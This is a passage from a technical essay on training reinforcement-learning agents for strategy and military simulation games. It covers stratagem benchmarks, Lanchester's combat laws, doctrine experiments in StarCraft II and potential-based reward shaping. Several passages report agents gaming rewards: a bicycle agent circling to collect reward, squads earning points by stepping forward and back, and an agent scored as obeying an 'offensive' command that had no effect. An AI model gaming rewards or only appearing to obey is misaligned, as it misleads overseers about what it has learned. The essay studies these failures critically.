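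Some of the measures track winning closely. In 44% of the combinations that Hong and colleagues could analyse, a measure explained at least 60% of the variation in win rates. Such measures don't help much in working out what an agent learned, because they give the same score to a clever victory and a crude one.

An older approach looks for patterns of play by checking the order and circumstances of actions. *Enabling and recognizing strategic play in strategy games* (Gordon, 2002) lists 43 strategies from *The Art of War*. For each, it gives the commands a game must offer to make the strategy possible and a rule for recognising it. One strategy, close to "Besiege Wei", is to force a well-placed enemy to move by attacking somewhere else. Its rule is met when a player's forces stand next to an enemy in an unassailable position and then leave to attack other enemy forces. On the depot map, a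 similar rule could look for a depot going down, Zerglings coming in, and the depot going up behind them.

These rules still can't detect why a player does something. Gordon counts a player as avoiding a stronger enemy if the player stands next to it for a while without attacking, so someone who has left the keyboard would pass. Deception is also difficult to include. Gordon checked 26 commands from his list against the strategy game *Age of Empires II* and found that it already had about half of them. The missing ones included pretending to be disorganised and pretending to prepare an attack. A computer opponent that follows fixed rules has no expectations to exploit, so he suggested that pretending could instead give a unit a defensive bonus, making it harder to defeat.

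A more convincing test of learning would change the map after training. The designer could delete the trigger that sends the Hellions and Marines home. Zealots that learned to threaten the base because it draws the enemy away should try something else when the enemy stays, at least if their training included some enemies who ignore the threat. Zealots that learned only to walk to the bottom right corner will still walk there. Moving the enemy's base to a different corner would also distinguish the two groups.

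### The retreat is part of the map

In the story, the Wei army turned back because its commander decided to, but on this map the designers made the Hellions and Marines turn back. They also adjusted the distances and numbers so that a direct rescue would probably fail. Because they arranged both in advance, the success of "Besiege Wei" on this map isn't evidence that the stratagem is good.

A sensible enemy might not retreat here. The Nexus is under fire when the game starts, while the Zealots still have to cross the map before they can attack. If the Nexus would fall before the Command Center, the enemy would do better to ignore the Zealots and finish the siege. The real Wei had much more at stake, because a capital is worth more to a state than a siege abroad. On the map, the two main buildings are worth the same, since losing either one ends the game.

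One answer to this objection is that benchmark designers may stipulate whatever they like. A chess problem composer can arrange the pieces so that giving up the queen forces checkmate in three moves. The problem still tests the solver, and no one thinks it proves that giving up queens is usually wise. Similarly, an agent that finds the indirect route without help has solved a hard search problem, regardless of how useful that route is elsewhere.

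This is a good defence of HLSMAC as a test of learning algorithms, but it doesn't support broader conclusions about strategy. Discussing which measures are associated with winning, Hong and colleagues call it a "fundamental strategic truth" that success depends on approaching and neutralising critical targets. But on the maps they cite, destroying such a target wins the game. The benchmark also can't show that stratagems improve training. Testing that would require training one group of agents on these maps and another on ordinary maps, then comparing them in games that neither group had seen.

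The 2025 paper predicted that most methods would fail "inevitably unless they follow the stratagem". RIIT's 93% shows that at least one map can be solved without following it. In the 2026 version, Hong and colleagues predict only that most methods will struggle.

A designer who wants to test the stratagem itself could let the enemy learn, so that it would go home only when that improved its chances of winning. The designer could then vary the uncertain numbers, such as how long the Nexus can hold out, to see when the threat works.

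### What the maps keep of Guiling and Maling

Ancient histories credit the rescue of Zhao to the Qi general Tian Ji and his adviser Sun Bin. In their account, before the march on Wei's capital, Sun Bin ordered an attack on the town of Pingling that he expected to fail, so that the Wei commander, Pang Juan, would think the Qi army was weak. Pang Juan then rushed back with too little caution, and the Qi army beat him at Guiling. The map leaves out the failed attack because a trigger reacts to the Zealots' position, so trying to make the enemy overconfident would have no effect. The historical rescue was also less complete than the one on the map, since by the usual account Wei still captured Zhao's capital and kept it until 351 BC.

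Both versions of the HLSMAC paper base the map "Lure your enemy onto the roof, then take away the ladder" on another of Sun Bin's victories, the battle of Maling in 341 BC, but they credit the trap there to Sun Tzu. Histories credit it to Sun Bin, so the paper repeats an old confusion between the two men, who are both called Master Sun.

The wrong name does not harm the map. The change to the story matters more, because the map leaves out the deception. At Maling, Sun Bin told his retreating Qi army to light fewer cooking fires each night. Pang Juan concluded that the soldiers were deserting, chased them with only his fastest troops, and ran into an ambush in a narrow valley. On the map, the player is meant to use an aircraft to carry four units to the high ground beside the enemy's main building. Ten Zerglings then run back to defend the building, and the player's units block the ramp.

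The enemy runs back because of nearly the same trigger as in "Besiege Wei", which "Clamour in the east" also uses. Three stratagems that a reader would tell apart therefore depend on one event in the game, the enemy's return when a unit comes near its base. An agent that learned to approach enemy bases would have the first step of all three without learning how a ruse differs from a threat.

### How combat rules decide which tactics pay

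Even without a trigger, the rules for who dies in a fight can make a tactic look good or bad. The expected solution to "Besiege Wei" relies on defeating the enemy in parts. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models that lead to opposite conclusions about how much this helps.

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sizes of two forces, and let $a$ and $b$ measure how effective each member of them is. In the first model, every soldier can fire at any enemy. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate that depends on the number of enemies shooting:

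$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$

These equations imply that $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant during the battle, which is why the model is called the square law. Suppose all soldiers are equally good and 100 of them fight 50. The larger side wins with $\sqrt{100^2 - 50^2}$, or about 87, survivors. If those 87 then fight another 50, about 71 survive. If the 100 had fought all 100 enemies at once, the two sides would have destroyed each other.

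In the other model, losses depend on the product of the two forces' sizes. This suits fire aimed at an area, where a larger target suffers more hits. Lanchester also argued for a linear result in ancient hand-to-hand combat, where soldiers fight one against one and extra men wait behind the front rank. The model is called the linear law because $aA - bB$ stays constant. The 100 lose 50 soldiers against the first group and 50 against the second, so none remain and dividing the enemy gives them no advantage.

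The same calculation applies roughly to the seven Zealots. Let $e$ be the effectiveness of one Zealot relative to one enemy, counting the eight Hellions and six Marines as equals. Under the square law, the Zealots beat all fourteen together if $7^2 e > 14^2$, so $e$ must exceed 4. If the Hellions arrive first and the Marines later, the Zealots need only $7^2 e > 8^2 + 6^2$, or $e$ above about 2.04. The scattered return therefore nearly halves the effectiveness they need. Under the linear law, they need $e$ above 2 in both cases. StarCraft mixes the two laws, since Marines can all fire at one target while Zealots have to crowd around it.

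A designer might hope that history shows which law is right. Early evidence was encouraging. In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the square law to American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945 and found a close match, although he had no daily record of Japanese losses. Later researchers had daily figures for both sides in two larger campaigns, the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944–45 and the battle of Kursk in 1943. They fitted a more general equation,

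$\frac{dB}{dt} = -aA^pB^q$

with a matching one for the other side. The square law corresponds to $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, and the linear law to $p = q = 1$.

The results disagreed. In 1995 Jerome Bracken found that the linear law fitted the first ten days of the Ardennes campaign. Three years later, Ronald Fricker used the whole campaign, added air attacks, and found that a side's losses depended more on its own size than on the enemy's. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes examined both battles and explained the disagreement by showing that many different values of $p$ and $q$ fitted the data about equally well. Neither law fitted very well or was consistently better than the other. One likely reason is that armies of this size change little from day to day, so it is hard to tell from the data which exponents are right. Real losses also depend on who is attacking, the terrain, and the weather,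 while the equations keep $a$ and $b$ fixed.

These tests cover whole campaigns, and a fight between two small groups may follow one of the laws more closely. Still, a designer can't look up the historically correct combat rule, so it is another thing to vary before trusting a tactic.

*BattleAgent* (Lin, Hua and colleagues, 2024) simulated four medieval battles, including Crécy and Agincourt. Language models played the commanders, who chose from 51 actions, such as digging trenches or charging with cavalry, every fifteen minutes of simulated time. GPT-4, rather than an equation, then estimated the casualties from the actions, weapons, troop numbers and terrain. The commanders didn't learn from one battle to the next, so this wasn't a training environment, but a designer could use the same method to build one.

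The simulated battles often had the right winner but the wrong number of casualties. At Poitiers in 1356, about 40 English men-at-arms died, according to the figures Lin and colleagues use. In the runs with GPT-4, the English lost close to 2,000 of their 6,000 men. An agent trained with such casualties would learn that an army defending a strong position loses about a third of its men. Casualties also depended on the model. For Falkirk in 1298, GPT-4 gave about 2,000 deaths on each side, which matches the historical estimate, while Claude 3 gave about 8,000 English and 6,000 Scottish deaths.

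Lin and colleagues hid the names, dates and places so that the models couldn't recall who had won, but their description of the English army at Crécy mentions "tactical innovations and effective use of the longbow". The people who write such descriptions know the result, and Fischhoff's students showed that knowing a result greatly changes which facts seem important. A model that reads about effective longbows has a strong hint about the outcome, even if it doesn't recognise the battle.

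## Does military doctrine help agents learn?

Army manuals are easier to turn into an environment than classical sayings, because they often contain diagrams with named roles, routes and ordered steps. In *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements* (2021), Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, tested whether one diagram from a US Army manual helped agents learn to win a small battle in StarCraft II. The diagram shows a single envelopment, in which one part of a force pins the enemy from the front while the other goes around to the side or rear.

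### The envelopment experiment

Two sides of eight marines fight on a map with two hills that block movement and fire. Learning agents control one side, in two teams of four, and StarCraft's built-in computer player controls the other. The enemy advances when a marine enters one of two zones that act as sensors. The agents receive 10 points for each enemy they kill and another 200 for killing all eight, and they lose no points when their own marines die. A game lasts at most 120 steps.

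Basak and colleagues trained ten models in each of four conditions, using the same learning algorithm and one million steps for each model. Three of the conditions included a "fog of war," under which the enemy could attack only a team that had tripped a sensor.

| Condition | How the two teams begin | Whom the enemy may attack | Mean win rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doctrine | Together | Only a team that has tripped a sensor | 0.70 | 0.48 |
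| Doctrinal positions, fog | Apart, as in the manual | Only a team that has tripped a sensor | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Scripted manoeuvre, fog | Apart; a script moves them into place before the agents take over | Only a team that has tripped a sensor | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Doctrinal positions, no fog | Apart, as in the manual | Both teams, once either trips a sensor | 1.00 | 0 |

Three of the ten models without doctrine learned to do nothing. They lost almost no marines, killed almost no enemies, and let the time run out. Their early random moves probably seldom led to a kill, which left them with nothing to learn from. Different starting positions could help by making early kills more common. Unlike the agents on the "Lure the tiger" map, which were probably avoiding a penalty, these models had no penalty for deaths to avoid.

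The team also tried the manoeuvre without learning. A script moved the marines into place, and the built-in computer player then controlled them in the fight. With unlimited sight and weapon range, these marines won every game. With the shorter range that the learning agents had, they did worse than any other group. Whether the manoeuvre worked thus depended heavily on the range the designers chose.

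### What ten training runs can show

Basak and colleagues conclude that doctrine gave the agents an advantage over learning alone. The perfect score, apparently the best evidence for this, has no matching baseline because that condition also removed the fog of war. Removing the fog may have made the agents' task harder, since the enemy could attack both teams, or easier, if the enemy divided its fire. To separate the effects of doctrine and fog, the experiment needed a fifth condition with neither.

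The two conditions that differ only in their starting positions scored 0.91 and 0.70. Welch's t-test compares such a gap with the uncertainty in it:

$t = \frac{0.9125 - 0.7000}{\sqrt{0.2659^2/10 + 0.4831^2/10}} \approx 1.22$

If the starting positions made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 24% of such experiments. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.16 to 0.59, so the data fit a large benefit, no benefit or a modest harm.

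The standard deviations suggest that each average combines models that nearly always won with a few that rarely or never did. Seven models that always win and three that never win would produce a mean of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.48. The figures for doctrinal positions with fog fit nine models that won nearly every game and one that won about a sixth of them. In effect, the experiment compared nine successes in ten with seven in ten. Fisher's exact test suits such counts better than Welch's test, and it gives a 58% chance of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. Even for ten successes against seven, the figure would be 21%. Basak and colleagues would have needed about 60 models per condition to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 70%.

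More runs wouldn't have fixed the design, because the researchers tested each group from the positions in which it had trained. Marines that start in two places may have an easier battle, whether or not the positions taught them anything. Testing every model from the same starting positions would show what the agents had learned. Placing the two teams apart at random would also show whether the manual's positions are better than any other split.

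Doctrine didn't speed up learning either, although Basak and colleagues had hoped it would reduce the exploration needed. Among the models that succeeded, those without doctrine reached a high win rate sooner than those with it, which took roughly 500,000 to 700,000 steps. The possible benefit of doctrine is fewer failed runs, but a crude alternative is to train more than one model. If 70% of runs succeed, training two models will give at least one good one 91% of the time, using twice the computation.

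Casualties are somewhat better evidence for doctrine. The seven successful models without it lost between three and four marines per game on average, compared with 1.8 for doctrinal positions without fog and 2.1 with fog. The reward didn't include these losses, so the agents weren't trained to reduce them. But this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of what the agents learned from the effect of their starting positions.

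### How the agents used the enemy's queue

When both teams trip a sensor, the built-in player puts them in a queue and deals with them in order, first in, first out. The best model without doctrine exploited this rule. Its marines advanced far enough to trip a sensor and then fell back, and the ones that the enemy was chasing moved behind the others. The enemy kept following them and came under fire from marines whose turn hadn't come. Only one of the ten models learned this trick. (Basak and colleagues once describe the enemy as responding to the most recent sensor instead, so the exact rule is uncertain.)

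The models with doctrinal positions also benefited from the enemy's rules. One team tripped a sensor and retreated, drawing the enemy past a hill. The other team waited beside the hill without tripping a sensor, then attacked from the side. Under fog of war, the enemy wasn't allowed to attack the hidden team. But the same ambush won in all ten models without fog, where the enemy could attack both teams, so it didn't depend entirely on this restriction.

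Basak and colleagues seem too harsh when they write that learning alone produced no useful coordinated behaviour of military relevance. Seven of the ten models won, and the best one coordinated a retreat with concentrated fire. That retreat might fail against an enemy that returns fire at whoever is shooting. The team's suggestion to change the order of the queue in future experiments would test this directly, and the doctrinal models need the same test.

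### Objectives given in words

In the envelopment experiment, doctrine was fixed before training, but in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) wanted a human operator to be able to redirect a trained agent during a battle. The team, from Airbus and the German armed forces, used ReLeGSim, a turn-based simulation in which an attacker tries to take an area that a defender has to hold. Each commands up to ten companies.

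The operator gives the agent an objective in words, such as winning as quickly or with as few losses as possible. The agent responds with orders built from a vocabulary of 22 items, including the ten digits, the verbs "attack", "move" and "observe", and names for units and types of support. A filter removes meaningless orders, such as two verbs in a row or an order to a destroyed unit. Hand-written rules then carry out the remaining orders. Möbius and colleagues stress that writing these rules requires expert knowledge of military operations, and that the quality of the agent depends on them.

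Each objective has its own reward, so the same battle can earn different scores depending on the objective. Training follows a curriculum. At first, the agent has one fixed objective and some extra rewards to help it learn, including one for producing meaningful orders. Later, the program picks several objectives at random and adds their rewards with different weights. A full training run takes a billion simulation steps, or about a week on the team's server.

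Möbius and colleagues show that one trained agent moves its companies differently when told to attack quickly than when told to limit losses. They also found that an agent trained on three objectives learned more slowly at first than one trained on a single objective but did better later, which they attribute to wider exploration. They don't say how many training runs they made, which matters because identical runs can differ a lot, as the envelopment experiment shows.

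Neither result shows that the agent followed doctrine. "As few losses as possible" is a preferred outcome, while doctrine is mostly about how to reach one. Möbius and colleagues didn't measure whether the companies' movements agreed with any manual, and they describe their system as groundwork for future agents that will uphold doctrine. Much of the doctrine in ReLeGSim is probably in the hand-written rules, which the agent can't change.

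### Does the command change anything?

Measuring whether an agent obeys commands is difficult even when the commands are simple. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to follow 16 commands in MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research. The commands covered the economy, the types of soldier to build, the army's posture and the use of workers. Each had a test that the program could run, such as whether the agent had produced the requested soldiers in time.

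The agent received one reward for playing well and others for following its commands. After each round of training, the program adjusted the weight $\lambda$ of each command's reward according to the command's recent success rate $\bar{\rho}$:

$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(0.8 - \bar{\rho})$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive number. The weight rises when the agent carries out a command less than 80% of the time and falls when it does so more often. By the end of training, all 16 success rates were between 75% and 100%.

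Leenders and colleagues then froze the agent and played pairs of games that were meant to differ in a single command. A command to build heavy soldiers raised their share of the new army from 0% to 100%. A command to go on the offensive had no measurable effect. On a scale from 0 at the agent's own base to 1 at the enemy's, the army's average position was 0.463 with the command and 0.469 without it. Yet in training, the agent was counted as succeeding at this command 79% of the time. A command to harass the enemy with workers also had a 79% success rate in training and no measurable effect in the paired games.

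Some commands asked for things the agent did anyway, so it could appear obedient even if it ignored them. The program also issued the offensive order only when the agent already had an army, which made the test easier to pass. Leenders and colleagues therefore recommend measuring obedience by comparing games with and without a command. Möbius and colleagues could do this in ReLeGSim by running many pairs of battles under different instructions.

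Training with commands seemed to improve play, as training with several objectives had in ReLeGSim. The agent won 97% and 34% of its games against two strong opponents it hadn't met in training, while an agent trained without commands won 55% and 1%. A fixed set of commands for each opponent worked about as well as choosing commands to suit the moment, so the advantage didn't come from that choice. But Leenders and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind, so part of the difference in win rates may be luck.

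### Turning a military task into rewards

Corbett (2026) put military know-how into the reward function for *AGAMOTTO*, a US Army prototype meant to help leaders of small units compare plans in a simulator. Corbett translated a standard army task, "attack to destroy", into points. A squad of about ten soldiers gained 5 points for destroying an enemy squad of similar size and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed. It lost 5 points if the enemy destroyed it and 0.5 for each of its own dead. It also gained 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy and lost 0.0008 for each that took it farther away.

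The baseline agent averaged 7.75 points per game without killing anyone. Two variants, one without a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations and one with a shorter planning horizon, averaged 8.20 and 8.66, also without a kill. The only other positive reward in the table is for getting closer, so most of these points must have come from it.

Corbett thinks the learning algorithm settled too early on a mediocre solution. The rewards help explain why. A game lasts up to 5,000 decisions, so approaching the enemy can earn up to 10 points, while destroying a squad of ten earns 9.5 and ends the game. A squad that just steps forward and back gains 0.0012 points on each round trip. The agents also observed only their own position and the objective's, which gave them little to base tactics on.

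The squad did make kills in one variant, where Corbett removed the points for individual deaths on both sides. It averaged one kill and half a loss per game, still well short of success. Removing the penalty for losses may have made fighting more attractive, but he reports only one result for each variant. He proposes giving future agents the leader's plan as an example to copy and improve on, but hasn't tested this yet.

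Extra caution also led to passive play in Wang and Soatto's *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project. The project simplifies Hedgemony, a game from the research organisation RAND in which defence planners divide limited resources among competing needs. Two agents with different roles learn by self-play in 20-turn games, mostly against saved copies of earlier opponents. With the game's own scoring, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations.

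Wang and Soatto then added either a larger penalty for bad outcomes or a penalty for taking action, hoping for more disciplined strategies. Instead, both sides often became passive and let the game run out of time. Wang and Soatto suggest that Hedgemony already rewards caution, so the new terms rewarded it a second time.

A penalty meant to make each side careful can also have this effect by making a fight worth less than a timeout to both. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a timeout 0. Two equal players can expect 0 from fighting, the same as from a timeout. If a loss is worth −2 instead, fighting is worth −0.5 on average, so both players do better by avoiding it.

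Wang and Soatto didn't compare their agents with human players, and the agents with extra penalties never learned steadily enough for a comparison of styles. They don't give the sizes of the penalties, and smaller ones might do less damage. The successful agents also learned from more than the scoring. Each side first practised for 150 million steps against an opponent that followed human-written rules, because two beginners can reinforce each other's bad habits.

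### Scripts for the soldiers, learning for the commander

Human rules had a larger measured benefit in a simulation from the US Naval Postgraduate School. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) divided the work between a learning "manager" and scripts. The manager chose an area of the map for each group of three units, and the scripts moved the units there and controlled how they fought. The score counted damage to the enemy and control of towns, minus the enemy's totals for both.

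Across five training runs, this combination averaged 490 points against a scripted opponent. Agents that learned to control every unit directly averaged −603. Scripts alone averaged −0.9 according to Black and Darken, although the five results they list average about 45. The combination beat the scripts in all five runs, by between 131 and 735 points. Black and Darken base their significance tests on 100,000 games per run, which is little help in predicting how a new training run would turn out. But if each run is treated as a single result, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is still only about 2%.

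This is better statistical evidence than the envelopment experiment offers, but it doesn't show that the scripts contained good tactics. The manager chose from only 49 areas and made far fewer decisions than agents that controlled each unit, so it had an easier problem to learn. The agents with direct control were also still improving when training stopped. Training a manager with deliberately poor scripts would help separate the benefit of the tactics from the benefit of a simpler problem. Black and Darken also trained and tested the manager against the same scripted opponent, so it may have learned that opponent's weaknesses.

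Copying an army's chain of command doesn't seem to be enough. In an earlier dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) built a hierarchy of learning commanders, managers and operators to match military decision-making, but initial tests showed no improvement in performance.

In smaller battles, learning may do well without scripts. In *From Rules to Reasoning*, Straford, Reliford and Milligan report that learning agents with a memory consistently beat rule-based ones at capture the flag, played between two teams of three drones. They give no win rates or number of training runs, so readers can't check how large or reliable the advantage was.

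### Doctrine as a means or a requirement

Basak and colleagues wanted to know whether doctrine would produce more realistic behaviour, better performance, or both. These are different goals. If doctrine is a means to winning, the designer wants the policy $\pi$ with the best performance $J(\pi)$, and the agent may abandon doctrine whenever something else works better. If doctrine is a requirement, the designer wants the best $J(\pi)$ among policies whose adherence to doctrine, $A(\pi)$, reaches some minimum. Leenders and colleagues set up their training the second way, requiring a success rate of at least 80% for each command.

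The ambush that the marines learned shows why it matters whether doctrine is a means to winning or a requirement. In the manual, the frontal force holds the enemy in place, but in all ten models with doctrinal positions and no fog, the frontal team retreated instead. These models won every game, and the doctrinal positions may have led the agents to something better than the original manoeuvre. But if following doctrine was a requirement, none of the models met it.

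An agent that searches for weaknesses in a plan should be free to ignore doctrine, while a simulated enemy for army exercises may have to follow it. Even then, a strict rule may be too demanding. Basak and colleagues describe doctrine as a guide to action, and officers can depart from it for good reasons. A program that only checks positions against a diagram can't distinguish a sensible departure from a mistake. Experienced officers could judge replays instead, without knowing how the agents were trained or who won, which would limit hindsight bias.

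A fair test also has to decide the winner without rewarding adherence to doctrine directly. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) scores computer-generated battle plans with a doctrinal rubric, whose criteria include a clear objective and a good balance of forces. It then tests the plans in a simple simulated battle, but multiplies each side's combat power by a factor that depends partly on how well its plan follows doctrine. This builds an advantage for doctrinal plans into the rules, much as the Zealots' threat worked because a trigger sent the enemy home. Without that factor, the battle could show whether plans that score higher on the rubric do better.

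## How can tactical judgement be rewarded without changing what counts as best play?

Rewarding an agent for a tactic can teach it to repeat the tactic instead of winning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on half of each circle.

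*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the standard remedy, illustrates the problem using a row of five places with the goal at the right-hand end. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose a designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. A step to the right then earns 2 points overall and a step to the left loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point on every round trip and does best by never finishing. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every move to the left, a round trip loses 2 points, as it did with the original rewards.

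### Why the extra rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general theorem. The designer gives every state $s$ a score, its potential $\Phi(s)$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem says that every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the other way round.

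To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$

The potential of each state in the middle is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's average total reward by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. As Klassen points out, a nearly best policy also stays nearly best, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

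In the squad game, a bonus of 0.05 per turn made it worthwhile to stand beside the defender and wait. Suppose the designer instead gives each squad beside the defender a potential of 2, twice the value of a win. With $\gamma = 1$, a squad gains 2 points when it steps beside the defender, loses 2 when it steps away or leaves the game, and gains nothing by waiting. When the game ends, the potential falls to zero, so the agent loses 2 points for each squad still beside the defender. The shaping rewards therefore add up to zero in every game, even with a potential this large.

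### Conditions for the guarantee

The repayment at the end is easy to forget. Without it, two squads that stand beside the defender until time runs out keep 4 points. Two squads that attack from the side win at the first attempt 60% of the time and keep 4 points on top of the 1 for winning. They win at the second attempt 24% of the time, with only one squad left, and lose everything 16% of the time. Their average is

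$0.6 \times 5 + 0.24 \times 3 + 0.16 \times (-1) = 3.56$

so the best policy is now to wait. With the repayment, waiting scores 0 and attacking scores 0.68, as in the original game. (When $\gamma = 1$, any final potential will do as long as it is the same for every ending.)

The discount factor in the formula also has to match the one the agent uses. Suppose the agent discounts with $\gamma = 0.95$, but the designer rewards the plain change in potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. A squad gains 2 points for stepping beside the defender. If it steps away thirty turns later, the 2-point loss is discounted to only 0.43 points, so the squad again gains by waiting. The correct formula subtracts 0.1 points for every turn the squad waits, which removes that gain.

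If there is no discounting, every episode must also end eventually, whatever the agent does. The forty-turn limit ensures this in the squad game. The potential must depend only on the state, so a bonus for attacking from the side doesn't qualify, because it rewards an action. The designer could record in the state whether a side attack has taken place and give that record a potential, but the agent would lose the resulting bonus at the end of the episode.

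Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some task. So if a designer doesn't know the environment's rules, no other form is guaranteed to be safe. More reward changes are safe for a single known task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set that preserves the best policies. For example, a small penalty for frontal attacks isn't potential-based, but in the squad game it doesn't change the best plan from the starting position, because that plan never includes a frontal attack.

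### What a good potential estimates

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of the state, meaning the total reward that the best policy would still collect from there. With that potential, a good move scores zero on average and a bad move scores less than zero, so the agent can tell them apart before the game ends. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train an agent, but experienced players estimate them all the time, as when a chess player says that White is slightly better.

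Advice that comes as a series of steps can also become a potential. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid world where the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, paying 1 point per step. If the whole trip takes about $t$ steps and the agent has completed $n$ of the five stages, their potential is

$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$

With $t = 40$ and two flags collected, the potential is −20, since the agent probably has about 20 steps left. A designer could treat a manoeuvre from an army manual the same way, with one stage each for pinning the enemy, going around it, and attacking. An agent that found a quicker way to win would lose no reward by skipping a stage.

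### Advice as a first guess

Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values. The entry $Q(s, a)$ estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that use such a table. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$.

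After each move, a learner corrects its entry in proportion to an error, the difference between what it expected and what it now expects. For the first learner, the error is

$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$

The second learner's entries are larger by the potential, so its error is

$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s', a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s, a) + \Phi(s)\right]$

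The two expressions are equal, so learners with the same experiences make the same corrections throughout training. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the entries for one state. The potential adds the same amount to each of those entries, so under these rules the learners also choose actions with the same probabilities.

Potential-based advice is therefore a first guess that experience can correct, but a bad guess can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when a learner's initial estimates are too low, the time it takes to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In environments without randomness, estimates that are too high keep this time within a polynomial bound, because the agent tries each overrated option and moves on. If a designer wrongly gives the flanks a low potential,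 the agent may take a very long time to find out that side attacks work.

*RECREG* (2026), a paper on learning under safety rules, reports a test of a potential generated automatically from a formal description of the task. In one small grid world, this potential made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a worse policy than it could have found. A different shaping method avoided both problems. This is only one test, but it shows that an agent can fail to find the best policy even when shaping preserves it.

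### When the opponent is learning too

In a game with several learning players, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. This follows from the single-player theorem. If all but one player's policies stay fixed, those players are part of the environment, so shaping doesn't change which policies are best for the remaining player. The same holds for every player, even if their potentials differ.

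Devlin and Kudenko also found in experiments that shaping can change which policies the players end up with, because it affects what they explore. Suppose two allied squads can win by both going left or by both going right, but not by splitting up. Both plans are equilibria, and a potential that favours the left will probably lead the squads there. If the plan on the right wins more often, the squads end up in the worse equilibrium, and neither can do better by switching sides alone.

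Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss don't have this problem, because every equilibrium policy guarantees the same average result against a perfect opponent. Training may still stop far from any equilibrium, and shaping can affect how close it gets.

### Scoring a position in Generals.io

In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) used a potential to train an agent for Generals.io, a browser game with thousands of regular players. Two players on a grid each try to capture the other's general, a base that starts out of sight. Both make a move every half second. They see only their own cells and the cells around them, but a scoreboard shows each side's land and army size.

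The main decision is where to invest army units. An ordinary cell produces one unit every fifty moves, while a general or a castle produces one every two moves, as much as 25 ordinary cells. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units, which the castle takes 80 to 100 moves to replace. Until then, the capture leaves the player weaker.

Straka and Schmid's potential compares the two sides' land, armies and castles:

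$\Phi = 0.3\,\phi_{\text{land}} + 0.3\,\phi_{\text{army}} + 0.4\,\phi_{\text{castle}}, \qquad \phi_x = \frac{\log(x_{\text{agent}}/x_{\text{enemy}})}{\log m}$

Here $m$ is a maximum ratio that keeps each part between −1 and 1. The logarithm makes the score symmetric, so one player's potential is the negative of the other's. For example, a player with twice the enemy's land and a player with half the enemy's land get scores of equal size and opposite sign.

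The paper doesn't give the value of the maximum ratio $m$, so this example uses 8. If the agent has as much land as the enemy, half the army, and twice as many castles, the land adds nothing. Since $\log 2/\log 8 = 1/3$, the army contributes −0.1 and the castles about +0.133. The total of about +0.03 puts the agent slightly ahead. A different maximum ratio would change the size of this number but not its sign. With equal land and twice the enemy's castles, a player would be level with about 40% of the enemy's army.

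Many players would want to qualify the strategic judgement in these weights. Half an army may be enough when the enemy is far away, but not when it is next to the general. Straka and Schmid show a position in which blue has bought two castles while red took more land. Red has 36 units within two moves of the blue general and can win immediately. They say blue put too much into castles, but a potential based on totals doesn't depend on where the red army is. Under the theorem, this flaw can slow learning but can't make buying castles the best play in a position where it loses.

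A flat bonus for each capture lacks this protection. Suppose each player starts with two castles and they fight repeatedly over one of the enemy's castles. The table compares a bonus of 0.2 per capture with the change in potential, again with a maximum ratio of 8 and no discounting.

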